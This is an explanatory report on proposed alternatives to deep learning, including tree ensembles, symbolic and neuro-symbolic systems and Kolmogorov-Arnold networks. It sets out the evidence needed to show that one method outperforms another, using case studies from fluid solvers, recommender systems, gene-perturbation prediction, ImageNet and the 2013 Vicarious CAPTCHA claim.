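# Alternatives to deep learning: claims of better accuracy, robustness and interpretability, and the evidence they require

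## What counts as an alternative to deep learning, and why do people want one?

Deep learning means fitting neural networks with many layers to data. Most of the AI systems that the public knows, from image recognition to chatbots, use it. It is only one branch of machine learning, and researchers have proposed many other methods as more accurate, more robust, easier to understand or cheaper. Judging these claims requires knowing roughly what a neural network is and how people test one.

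A neural network is a long formula that turns one set of numbers into another. For a photograph of a handwritten digit, the inputs could be the brightness of every pixel and the outputs ten scores, one for each digit. In between lie layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function such as "replace anything below zero with zero", and sends the result to the next layer. Before training, the weights are random and so are the answers. Engineers then feed in examples whose right answers they know, measure the error, and move every weight slightly in the direction that makes the error smaller. This is gradient descent, and one line states it:

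new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

The backpropagation algorithm computes all the slopes in one sweep from the last layer to the first. After many repetitions, units in the middle layers respond to features that nobody programmed, such as horizontal strokes.

Training data are the examples used to set a model's weights. Engineers hold back other examples as test data, because a flexible method can memorise its training examples and still fail on new ones. Researchers also compare a new method's test score with that of an existing method, called the baseline. A method that scores 95 per cent has achieved little if a simple baseline scores 96.

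### The main families

In this report, an alternative to deep learning is a method whose main predictive or decision-making part is not a deep neural network. These methods fall into families that differ in what they learn and how.

Tree ensembles combine the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. Each tree learns a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the income below 30,000?", and uses the answers to make a prediction. In gradient-boosted versions such as XGBoost, each new tree corrects the errors left by those before it. Banks use tree ensembles to predict loan defaults from tabular data (data in rows and columns).

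Additive models learn one curve for each input and add up the heights of the curves. A rule list is a brief, ordered series of if-then statements that an algorithm fits to the data. A typical use of either is a hospital risk score that a doctor can check by hand.

Kernel methods predict a new case from its similarity to stored training examples, measured with a formula (the kernel) that a person picks in advance. Training determines how much weight each example gets. These methods suit small scientific datasets, such as a few hundred measurements of an alloy's strength.

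In a probabilistic program, a person writes down how the data could have arisen, including the random steps. An inference algorithm then uses the observations to estimate the probable values of the unknowns. Epidemiologists use this method to estimate the spread of a disease from incomplete case counts.

Program search solves a task by trying many short programs or rules until one reproduces the given examples. A familiar use is the spreadsheet feature that completes a column after the user has filled in two or three cells. Logical solvers take facts and constraints in formal notation and derive what follows, without learning anything from data. Chip makers use them to check designs.

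Brain-inspired systems copy some feature of nervous tissue that ordinary networks lack, such as units that exchange timed pulses, and are often designed for low-power sensors. Some of them train by gradient descent, which makes them a form of deep learning. Active-inference agents keep an explicit probabilistic model of their surroundings and choose actions expected to bring about preferred observations and reduce uncertainty. One example is AXIOM, which plays video games without neural networks.

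Each family has an inductive bias, the set of assumptions that determines how a method generalises beyond its training data. Additive models assume that inputs act more or less separately, trees assume that thresholds matter, and convolutional neural networks assume that an object is the same wherever it appears in an image. Every method needs such assumptions because, without any about how the data arose, no learning algorithm can outperform all others across all possible tasks. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, cites this theorem. It covers every conceivable task, including absurd ones, so it is still possible for one method to perform best on most tasks that people care about. But a claim that a method is better than deep learning is incomplete unless it names the tasks.

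### Cases on the boundary

Kolmogorov-Arnold networks have a reputation for being interpretable. An ordinary network learns its weights and keeps the function inside each unit fixed. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network learns the functions themselves, one flexible curve per input, and adds up the results, so a person can plot the curves and inspect them. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) presents these networks as an alternative to multilayer perceptrons, the plainest kind of neural network. *LabelKAN* (2026), which uses them to predict bird communities, describes them as "a new deep learning model" that is slower to train but tends to be smaller and easier to read. They are deep learning models because they stack layers and learn their own features. If they outperform an equally well-tuned perceptron, that is an improvement within deep learning.

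Tabular foundation models are easy to mistake for alternatives to deep learning because they compete on tabular data, where tree ensembles are strong. The best known, TabPFN, is a neural network, so its wins over XGBoost count as wins for a neural method. It is pretrained on a very large number of artificial tables. Given a new table with some answers filled in, it predicts the missing ones without retraining. Rezaee points out that its inductive bias comes mainly from those artificial tasks and hardly at all from a design specialised for tables.

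Neuro-symbolic systems are only partly an alternative to deep learning, because they join a neural network to explicit rules, programs or a logical solver. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) gives AlphaGeometry, Google DeepMind's solver of olympiad geometry problems, as a leading example. Its neural network suggests points and lines to add to the figure, and a symbolic engine deduces what follows from them. The label is broad, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent advocate of the approach, told the magazine that it covers "a very large universe". His *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026) also applies it to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code showed that Claude Code is built around a 3,167-line file of conventional if-then logic with 486 branch points.

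Asking which part of a system makes the decisions is more useful than counting any deterministic loop around a language model as an alternative to deep learning. By that looser standard, a language model with a calculator would also count, and so would nearly every commercial system. In Claude Code, a language model chooses the next step and writes the program, so the system is deep learning with a good deal of conventional software around it. AlphaGeometry does count as an alternative, because its symbolic engine carries out the deductions.

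Some systems presented as alternatives replace the transformer but are still deep learning. The transformer is the network design behind today's large language models, which process text by letting every word draw on the words before it. In August 2026 the company Pathway (2026) announced results for BDH-CQ under the label "Post-Transformer architecture", and Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* took up the theme. BDH-CQ replaces the usual form of the transformer's mechanism with a memory that it updates as it reads, and it reasons by repeatedly transforming an internal state instead of writing out intermediate steps in words. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 29.5 per cent on the public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of inferring the hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another, at a computed cost of $0.0007 per puzzle.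 The system is still deep learning because it has 150 million parameters, trained in advance on a large collection of similar puzzles, and layers of the same units that ordinary networks use, which output either zero or a positive number.

### Marcus's complaints of 2018

Marcus's *Deep Learning* (2018) is a standard historical statement of the case against relying on deep learning alone. It lists ten weaknesses. According to Marcus, deep learning needed large amounts of data and transferred little of what it learned to new situations. It had no natural way to represent hierarchy, such as a clause inside a sentence, and it struggled with inferences that go beyond the words of a text. It was opaque, made poor use of prior knowledge, did not distinguish causes from correlations, and presumed a stable world. Its answers could not be fully trusted, and it was hard to do sound engineering with.

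He traced several of these to one fault, which he had found in a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to return whatever number they received, written in binary, and used only even numbers as examples. The networks handled even numbers they had never seen but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when given 15. Even numbers all end in 0 in binary, so the last output unit never had to switch on during training. The networks had only filled in the gaps between their examples and had not learned the rule, which a child would have seen.

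Eight years later, some of the ten complaints have held up much better than others. For most practical purposes, language models have resolved the ones about hierarchy and open-ended inference. Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to use deep learning on questions like whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Chatbots now routinely answer such questions, and they write programs with deeply nested loops and functions.

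Current language models partly resolve the complaint that deep learning needs too much data. Marcus's example was an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. A person can use the word after hearing the definition once, and so can a current language model. Researchers call this in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a task from instructions or a few examples without any change to its weights. But the model must first train on an enormous body of text. This pretraining also gave networks much of the background knowledge, and much of the ability to carry skills from one task to another, that Marcus found missing.

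Marcus's old experiment still has some relevance to extrapolation. Engdahl and colleagues froze BDH-CQ and gave it harder versions of the puzzles shown as examples. When the examples defined a new colour substitution, the model applied it correctly in all 96 trials. When the examples showed two to four bars sorted by height, the model was nearly perfect on up to five bars, but got only 29 of 36 right with six, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight. In a rerun with eight bars, adding a single eight-bar example raised the score from 0 to 13 out of 24. This is one small model, and far larger ones sort eight objects easily, but it fits the pattern Marcus described, in which performance is good near the examples and falls steeply beyond them.

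Opacity, misplaced trust, the assumption of a stable world and the lack of engineering guarantees all remain problems for deep learning. Whether language models represent causes or only reproduce causal talk is still disputed. Marcus's own assessment is harsher. In a later essay, *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he grants that larger scale has "undeniably helped" but holds that it has solved none of the problems on a more recent list of his. Even in 2018, though, he wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among many, which he compared to a power screwdriver, and combine it with symbolic methods.

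### Four reasons for wanting something else

People who work on alternatives give four reasons: interpretability, robustness, less data and less computation.

An interpretable model is one whose full calculation a person can follow, such as a short rule list. For a neural network, the usual substitute is a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the prediction and which may not match what the network computed. A robust system keeps working when conditions change, whether by accident, when the data in use differ from the training data (distribution shift), or by design, when someone alters an input slightly to cause a mistake (an adversarial example). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, cites a competition that found more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems.

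The safety argument combines these two reasons. Powerful systems will meet situations that nobody tested, and we can be confident about what they will do only if we understand the calculation well enough to predict it or can prove that certain outcomes cannot happen. Neither is currently possible for large neural networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, describes the concern that developers keep producing stronger systems while only partly understanding how they work, what they will do in new circumstances and how to keep them under control.

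Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, takes the argument furthest. He imagines a multiplying machine that consists only of an enormous table of stored products of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. A pocket calculator that passed the same tests would deserve trust, because engineers have a simple theory of how it multiplies and the tests confirm that theory. But no theory of the table is shorter than the table itself, so in Worden's view the tests show only that those 120 entries are right. He concludes that a neural network with billions of weights is in the same position, and that only symbolic AI or conventional software could keep it in check.

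The conclusion is too strong. If the 120 tests were drawn at random from the questions that users will ask, passing all of them puts the error rate below about 2.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and this requires no theory of how the machine works. Insurers and drug regulators routinely rely on this kind of reasoning. It fails when the questions in use differ from the ones tested or when an opponent searches for the bad entries, and it is a poor guide where even one error in a million is too many. Safety researchers expect trouble under these conditions, so Worden's argument holds for them but not for many ordinary uses.

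A system that is safe by design would satisfy the argument. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that most proposals for such systems either avoid neural networks or depart considerably from the standard way of training them. One proposal is to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as code that a computer can verify. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the limit of this approach with a physicist who could program a method for steering a rocket but not the procedure she uses to recognise her mother. The 2026 edition adds that such methods are not yet practical for the most capable systems. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) instead proposes building models whose own computations people can audit and interrupt while they run.

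Some alternatives to deep learning are also hard to interpret. Nobody can follow the sum of two thousand decision trees, so an ensemble of that size is about as opaque to a loan applicant as a neural network.

The argument that alternatives need less data rests on inductive bias, meaning the assumptions built into a method. The more a method assumes correctly, the fewer examples it needs, and the greater its sample efficiency. Scientific American describes a system by Jiayuan Mao that uses a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic procedure to answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a purely neural system needs 700,000 examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy. The hybrid needs a tenth as many, and it still reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth as many. It does not have to learn relational reasoning from examples, but this approach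 works only where the reasoning can be written as rules. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued since 2019 that such built-in knowledge helps at first but then loses to general methods that exploit more computing power. He describes the winning methods as "search and learning", however, and search is not a neural technique.

The fourth reason is to use less computation. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* reports a robotics comparison in which a hybrid used nearly a hundred times less energy than its neural rival, although he notes that the hybrid's designers had built it for that purpose. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a program-search system with no neural network. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor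 to the test used for BDH-CQ, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger say this matches the top three contest entries of 2025 at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, but those entries were scored on a different set of puzzles, which the organisers keep private.

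## What evidence shows that one method outperforms another?

Many claims that one method outperforms another have a gap like the one in AlexNot's comparison with the contest entries. A claim that other people can test has the following form:

on these tasks, by this measure, and with this budget of data, computation and tuning, method A scores better than method B.

Suppose a company tells a hospital that its neural network predicts which patients will return within a month better than decision trees do. If the company does not name the tasks, the network may have done better only on another hospital's patients. If it does not name the measure, the figure may be plain accuracy, and when one patient in ten returns, a program that always answers "no" is 90 per cent accurate. The hospital also needs to know how much data and computation the network requires, since it might need 500 records or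 five million, and an update might take five minutes or a week. The company should also report how much more it tuned its network than the decision trees. Finally, "decision trees" could mean a single tree or a carefully tuned XGBoost model, and the hospital has reason to switch only if the network beats the best available rival.

### Tuning budgets

Most methods have settings that a team must choose before training, such as the number of trees or the step size in gradient descent. The tuning budget is the number of configurations the team tries, or the computing time it uses, to find the best one. A method with a larger tuning budget can score higher than an equally good method with a smaller one.

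Suppose that all settings of both methods are equally good and that their scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.5 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, then

expected best of n scores = average + c × 0.5

where c is about 1.16 for n = 5 and about 2.25 for n = 50. The best of 5 settings will look about 0.6 points better than average, and the best of 50 about 1.1 points better. A team that tries 50 settings of its own method and 5 of a rival's, and then publishes the best score of each, can expect to win by half a point through luck alone.

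The usual remedy is to set aside validation data, separate from both the training data and the test data. The team picks the setting that scores best on the validation data and evaluates only the chosen model on the test data. Luck on the validation data does not carry over to the test data, so the spurious half point disappears. But some settings really are better than others, and trying fifty will usually find a better one than trying five, so both methods need equal tuning budgets. It also matters whether the budget counts settings or hours, since fifty versions of a tree ensemble may take minutes to train and fifty versions of a large network may take days.

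### Chance, repeated runs and the number of datasets

The sign test is a simple check that counts wins. If A and B are equally good, A's wins on ten datasets should behave like heads in ten coin tosses. Eight or more heads come up in 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and eight or more tails in another 56, so the probability of a result at least as lopsided as 8 to 2 is 112/1,024, or about 0.11. This is the p-value, and by convention scientists want it below 0.05 before they dismiss luck as the explanation. Eight wins out of ten fall short, but nine out of ten are enough (p = 0.02). So are 16 out of 20 (p = 0.01), even though that is the same share of wins as 8 out of 10.

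A comparison on only a few datasets can also fail to show a real difference. If method A has a 70 per cent chance of winning on any new dataset, it will win on at least nine out of ten datasets only about 15 per cent of the time. This is one reason rankings of methods for tabular data can reverse from one small study to the next.

The sign test does not correct for unequal tuning. If a team tries 50 settings of A and 5 of B and all of them are equally good, the best of the 55 scores belongs to A in ten cases out of eleven. Over ten datasets, A would then win nine or more about 77 per cent of the time, a statistically significant difference even though the methods are equally good. Adding more datasets would make the difference look more significant.

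Neural network results also vary by chance because random numbers determine a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the examples. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, single runs of two equally good methods will differ by at least half a point 48 per cent of the time. Averaging ten runs of each method reduces this to about 2.5 per cent.

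Datasets usually differ in difficulty far more than methods differ in quality, so a sound comparison pairs the scores dataset by dataset. Suppose A scores 71, 84, 93 and 62 on four datasets and B scores 70, 83, 91 and 61. The averages, 77.5 and 76.25, differ little compared with the spread of about thirty points between datasets. Pairing the scores shows that A does better on every dataset, by 1, 1, 2 and 1 points, though four wins are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125).

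### Data leakage

Data leakage happens when information from the test data reaches the training process or influences the choice between trained models. If a medical dataset has several scans of each patient, and some of a patient's scans are in the training data and others in the test data, the model can score well by recognising the patient rather than the disease. A team that uses the test score to decide when to stop training also leaks information. In both cases, the published score is higher than the model will achieve on new data.

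Language models have an additional problem, because their training text may include popular test sets that are on the internet. Rezaee cites work by Bordt and colleagues, who could not tell whether some apparently strong predictions on tabular data came from memorising the benchmark.

### Neural solvers for fluid flow

Engineers describe the flow of air and water with partial differential equations, which relate how a quantity changes over time to how it varies in space. Standard solvers approximate the answer on a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained neural networks on solved examples, hoping to get answers sooner.

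*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two conditions for a fair comparison between a neural solver and a standard one. The two must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard solver must be an efficient one for the equation being solved. Equal accuracy matters because a standard solver also runs faster when its user accepts a rougher answer, so the same solver can be many times faster at one accuracy setting than at another.

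A search for every article that applied machine learning to a fluid equation and compared its speed with a standard method found 82, of which 76 claimed that the new method outperformed the standard one. The reviewers judged that 60 of those 76 (79 per cent) broke at least one of the two conditions for a fair comparison, 14 met both, and 2 were doubtful. The articles that met both tended to report smaller gains.

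McGreivy and Hakim then reran the comparisons from ten articles against stronger baselines, and in seven cases the standard solver did better. The most cited article had reported a neural solver up to 1,000 times faster than the standard one, but it was 7 times faster than a more efficient method on a coarse grid. Another article had reported a twelvefold speed-up, but its method was 35 to 500 times slower than the stronger baseline. The ten articles were not a random sample. Most were highly cited and dealt with one or two dimensions and regular shapes, where standard solvers are very efficient, so that rate may not hold for flow around a complicated object in three dimensions.

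The review also found signs that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. Physics-informed neural networks, which learn to satisfy the equation directly, are known to be much slower than standard solvers at this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 articles that used them on fluid equations, only 5 mentioned relative speed in the abstract and only 7 mentioned it anywhere. By contrast, of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform a standard solver, 61 said so in the abstract. Published results would therefore give too favourable a picture even if every published comparison were fair. The search ended in April 2023 and the review left out weather, climate and many other applications, so its figures describe early neural solvers for fluids, not all of scientific machine learning.

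### Recommender systems

A recommender system suggests films, songs or articles based on users' past choices. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, tried to reproduce 18 deep-learning recommenders presented at four leading conferences between 2015 and 2018. They asked the original researchers for missing code and data, waited 30 days for replies, and succeeded with 7.

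They compared these seven neural methods with simple ones, such as the nearest-neighbour method, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes. Two items count as similar if the same people chose both. They tried 35 settings of each simple method on each dataset and ran the neural methods with the settings their inventors had reported as best. Six of the seven neural methods often lost to the simple ones. The seventh, Mult-VAE, beat the simple methods by 10 to 20 per cent. It also beat SLIM, a well-tuned linear model, by up to 5 per cent on the measures in its original paper, but on the Netflix data the two were almost equal (0.376 against 0.375) on the ranking score both had been optimised for.

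The paper on CMN, a recommendation method, gave the best settings for CMN but did not say how the baselines were tuned. It also left out the crudest baseline, which recommends the most popular items to everybody. On a small dataset of product reviews, this baseline put the item hidden for testing among its top five in 54 per cent of cases, against 42 per cent for CMN. The code for two other methods, MCRec and NCF, used the test data to set the length of training, which is leakage.

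A fourth method, SpectralCF, found 50 per cent more of the relevant films than the best baseline on the published split into training and test data. But popular films dominated the test data far more than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues made their own random splits, as the original paper described, and retuned the method, SpectralCF did no better than recommending the most popular films.

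In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues found that simple methods could beat 11 of the 12 neural recommenders they managed to reproduce. None of the computationally complex ones was consistently better than older learning methods such as linear models. Later papers used neural collaborative filtering (NCF) as a strong baseline, but a new network that beats NCF may still lose to a linear model. Both analyses cover papers published up to 2018, many of them tested on only a few hundred thousand ratings, so they do not show how newer recommenders perform on the much larger datasets that companies hold.

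Rezaee reports a similar check in forecasting. Tan and colleagues removed the language model from three widely cited systems for predicting time series. The systems forecast as well or better without it, with up to a thousand times less training and computing time.

### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

When one gene in a cell becomes more or less active, many others change in response. Laboratories can turn a chosen gene up or down and measure these changes, but human genes form roughly 200 million pairs, too many to test them all. Several groups have therefore pretrained large networks, called foundation models, on data from millions of cells and adapted them to predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

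Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models. For pairs of genes they used data in which a laboratory had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs together. The models learned from all the single changes and half the pairs, and then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random divisions of the data. The rival was a sum, calculated for each measured gene on a logarithmic scale:

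activity with A and B changed = activity with A changed + activity with B changed − activity in untouched cells

All seven models made substantially larger errors than this additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs. The baseline cannot predict interactions, in which two changes together have a surprising effect, and predicting them is a main reason for wanting a more complex model. But no model predicted interactions better than a baseline that always predicts no change from untouched cells.

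In a separate test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene that no experiment in the training data had changed. The simplest baseline was the average response to all the changes in the training data. For each model, the researchers calculated the ratio of its error to the baseline's and used resampling to estimate the ratio's uncertainty. This is a paired comparison of the kind described above. No deep model consistently beat the average, but a linear model given results from similar experiments in another type of cell did. The researchers used the deep models' default settings as far as possible and limited fine-tuning to three days, so more tuning might have helped. They asked the original developers to review their code for mistakes.

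Other researchers have since disputed what the result means. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets and also found comparable performance. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* argues that the measures are at fault. A useful measure should give a low score to a prediction that contains no information about the particular gene and a high score to a near-perfect one, but common measures such as mean squared error often fail to separate the two. With better-calibrated measures, deep models beat the average and the linear baselines across 14 datasets, and in some cases the additive one. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review, concludes that "the jury is still out" and that researchers should choose the measure to suit the intended use.

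An annual public contest has shown how much a comparison of methods depends on the measure. The Arc Institute in California withheld results from its experiments and invited teams to predict them. According to its *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, almost all first-year entries did worse than the baseline on average error per gene. The rules did not penalise this, so the leading teams concentrated on the other two measures, one of which could be raised simply by predicting larger changes. The institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) announced a score combining six measures for the second year, because a narrow score invites teams to optimise the score and not the biology.

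Teams in the 2026 Arc Virtual Cell Challenge had to predict the effect of turning down 300 genes in three types of cell for which they had no such experiments. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the top five teams all started with real measurements of the same genes in other cells and adjusted them to the new cell types. Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, won with 0.4399 points, using statistical methods on its own large collection of experiments. Two independent researchers came second with 0.3348 points, using public data and no pretrained model.

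The rankings below them were less certain. Arc found that changing how a team generated individual cells from the same average prediction could move the score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place. The predicted responses were also too similar across cell types, with a similarity of 0.77 to 0.89 compared with 0.55 in the measured responses. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models do not yet add much to a direct measurement in another cell type.

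That autumn, *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (2026) described another fault in the scoring. When a model predicts one average profile, evaluators commonly copy it once for every cell. The statistics then treat the copies as independent observations, so tiny predicted effects look significant. Random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, did best at the short cut-offs where this distortion matters less, and the plain average remained competitive.

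The latest results support both linear models and deep learning. In *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026), a linear model that trains in seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor outperformed deep models at transferring responses between cell types. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 1 December 2026) presented CellGemma, a Google DeepMind language model trained on more than 564 million cells. Across 32 test settings, it recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, against 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best published competitor of similar breadth. CellGemma learns how each response departs from the average, so it does not have to relearn the average itself. Its developers also used it to choose compounds for laboratory tests on cancer cells, and some of the compounds had the desired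 effect. Such a test rules out leakage, because the results did not exist when the model was trained.

Deep learning can therefore now beat the average baseline in this field. But the contest suggests a harder baseline, a real measurement of the same change in a different type of cell. CellGemma and the linear model were evaluated on different tests, so their results do not show which is better.

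### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks on equal terms

The same standard applies to methods proposed as improvements on ordinary networks, such as Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs). The 2024 paper that introduced KANs presented them as more accurate and more interpretable than multilayer perceptrons. Each connection in a KAN has a learned spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces. With the smallest settings in the original paper, a connection needs nine adjustable numbers where a perceptron needs one, so comparing networks of the same shape gives the KAN far more parameters.

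Models with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. In an example from *PowerMLP* (2024), a KAN with 24 parameters needs 564 arithmetic operations for one prediction, while a perceptron with 25 parameters needs 36. To account for such differences, *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two kinds of network twice on 28 datasets, once with equal numbers of parameters and once with equal numbers of operations.

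| Task | Datasets | Equal parameters | Equal operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting known formulas | 8 | KAN ahead on 7 | KAN ahead on 2, behind on 1, otherwise level |
| General machine learning | 8 | Perceptron ahead on 6, level on 1, behind on 1 | Same pattern |
| Images | 8 | Perceptron ahead on all | Perceptron ahead on all |
| Audio | 2 | Perceptron ahead on both | Perceptron ahead on both |
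| Text | 2 | One each | Perceptron ahead on both |

The perceptron's eight wins out of eight on images are very unlikely to be luck (sign test, p = 0.008). The KAN's seven wins out of eight on formulas narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.07), and most of that lead disappears when both models use the same number of operations.

Yu and colleagues scored each network by its best test result from any point in training, which is a form of leakage. This affected both the KANs and the perceptrons, but if anything it helped the KANs. On the general datasets, the paper's listed settings allow up to 288 versions of the KAN and 24 of the perceptron, so the KANs had more chances of a lucky score and still lost most of the comparisons.

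Yu and colleagues also replaced the fixed functions inside the perceptrons with learned splines, and the perceptrons then equalled or beat the KANs on all eight formula tasks. The KANs' lead on formulas therefore came from the splines, not the rest of the design. Splines suit smooth mathematical formulas, but they barely improved the perceptrons on images.

The original paper also reported that KANs keep old skills while learning new ones, based on tests with simple one-dimensional curves. That claim failed a more demanding test. Yu and colleagues trained a KAN and a perceptron, each with about 400,000 parameters, on handwritten digits in three stages: first 0 to 2, then 3 to 5, then 6 to 9. Afterwards, the KAN's accuracy was zero on the first two groups and 95 per cent on the last, while the perceptron's was 74, 65 and 88 per cent. None of these experiments measured whether people understand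 a KAN better, so the claim of interpretability needs separate evidence.

Later work has confirmed that KANs can be slow to train, and its accuracy results are more mixed. In *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026), which covers 12 datasets, the KANs had about 16 times as many parameters as the perceptrons and took more than 30 seconds to train on every dataset, while the perceptrons rarely took more than five. *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found the best perceptron slightly but systematically more accurate than the best KAN. However, the best KAN was much smaller and trained significantly faster, because the perceptron needed many more layers. The paper therefore does not name a winner from the two best models alone, and treats a comparison at similar size as a separate question.

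## Why do results on standard benchmarks count for more than results on one's own test?

The inventor of a method often chooses the test used to compare it with others, and equal tuning and repeated runs do not help if that test favours the inventor's method. Researchers therefore trust standard benchmarks more than self-made ones, which are designed by the people proposing a method. A standard benchmark is a public test with fixed data and scoring that many groups, including rivals, have used. Neural networks were once the challengers, and they won over computer vision researchers with their results on a test that their rivals had already accepted.

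### The ImageNet contest of 2012

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted by what they show. From 2010 its makers ran an annual contest on part of it, with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that the organisers published the test photographs but kept the correct labels secret. Each team ran its program on the photographs, sent the answers to the organisers' server and learned the results when the competition closed. A program could offer five labels for each photograph, and the top-5 error was the percentage of photographs for which none of the five was right.

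The best early entries relied on features that engineers had designed. For example, a program measured the directions of edges in each small patch of a photograph, condensed the measurements into a list of numbers, and passed the list to a simpler learning method that sorted the photographs into categories. Systems of this kind won with error rates of 28.2 per cent in 2010 and 25.8 per cent in 2011.

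In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a deep convolutional network, later nicknamed AlexNet, that learned its features directly from the pixels. When all the systems used the same training data, its error was 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.2 per cent for the best hand-designed system, from the University of Tokyo. Oxford's system had 27.0 per cent and Xerox's 27.1. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3 per cent, but that figure comes from entries that also trained on extra ImageNet photographs.

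Three experienced laboratories finished within a point of one another, and the network beat them by almost ten points. The test set held 100,000 photographs, so chance in which photographs were chosen could change a score by only a few tenths of a point. The losing teams had entered the same contest under the same rules, so they had few grounds to dispute the result. By 2014 all the top contestants were using convolutional networks.

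The ImageNet contest did not show that networks were better with little data, and the hand-designed systems might still have won with only a few thousand labelled photographs. ImageNet had 1.4 million images, while PASCAL VOC, the older contest on which the organisers modelled theirs, had about 22,000 images in 20 categories in 2012. Russakovsky and colleagues say that the amount of training data, efficient code and graphics processors made it possible to learn networks directly from images.

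### The Vicarious announcement

In October 2013 a Californian start-up called Vicarious announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the images of warped letters that websites use to keep out automated programs, up to 90 per cent of the time. Vicarious called its design a Recursive Cortical Network, after the brain's cortex, and said it needed only a few training images where deep learning needed thousands. Scientific American's *Software Firm Claims Breakthrough in Computer Vision Will Lead to Better AI* reports that the company had raised $15 million the year before and showed the software on video without publishing a paper. Co-founder Dileep George said that publishing papers was "very constraining" because it made researchers think one year ahead. His co-founder, Scott Phoenix, said they did not want to give spammers ideas.

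John Bohannan, a reporter from *Science*, tested the software over Skype with CAPTCHAs he found on the internet. According to io9's *Tech company claims “major breakthrough” in developing AI*, it solved one from PayPal immediately but failed on two others, one with Cyrillic letters and one with a chessboard pattern. Phoenix explained that they had not trained it on other languages.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks who was then at New York University, called the announcement a textbook example of AI hype in a post copied in the mailing-list thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013). He mainly argued that it is easy to claim success on a dataset you have put together yourself, because there is no risk that somebody else will beat you. He also thought CAPTCHAs were a poor test, because hardly anyone except spammers and security researchers wanted to break them,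 so records would be easy to set. Recognising objects in photographs was much harder, he said, and deep learning systems at Google and Baidu were already doing it. He added that separating and recognising a string of characters at the same time was not new, and linked to demonstrations of a twenty-year-old system that did so.

LeCun advised journalists not to believe AI start-ups "unless they produce state of the art results on widely accepted benchmarks", citing the ImageNet contest as an example for images. He told them to be even more suspicious of companies that claimed to copy the brain. By his count, AI had "died" about four times in five decades because people made wild claims they could not deliver on, and two of those collapses affected neural networks.

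George replied that CAPTCHAs contain many of the problems that make vision hard in general. He said the 90 per cent came from 10,000 images downloaded from reCAPTCHA, Google's CAPTCHA service, and he posted a link where anyone could download them. He said the software also recognised objects and that Vicarious would publish results on standard benchmarks later. He dismissed the twenty-year-old system because the letters in LeCun's video were well separated, and said he would like to see any current system read modern CAPTCHAs. He also asked whether LeCun had objected in the same way to Watson, the IBM program that won a television quiz, and said it was sometimes good to show results that ordinary people could relate to.

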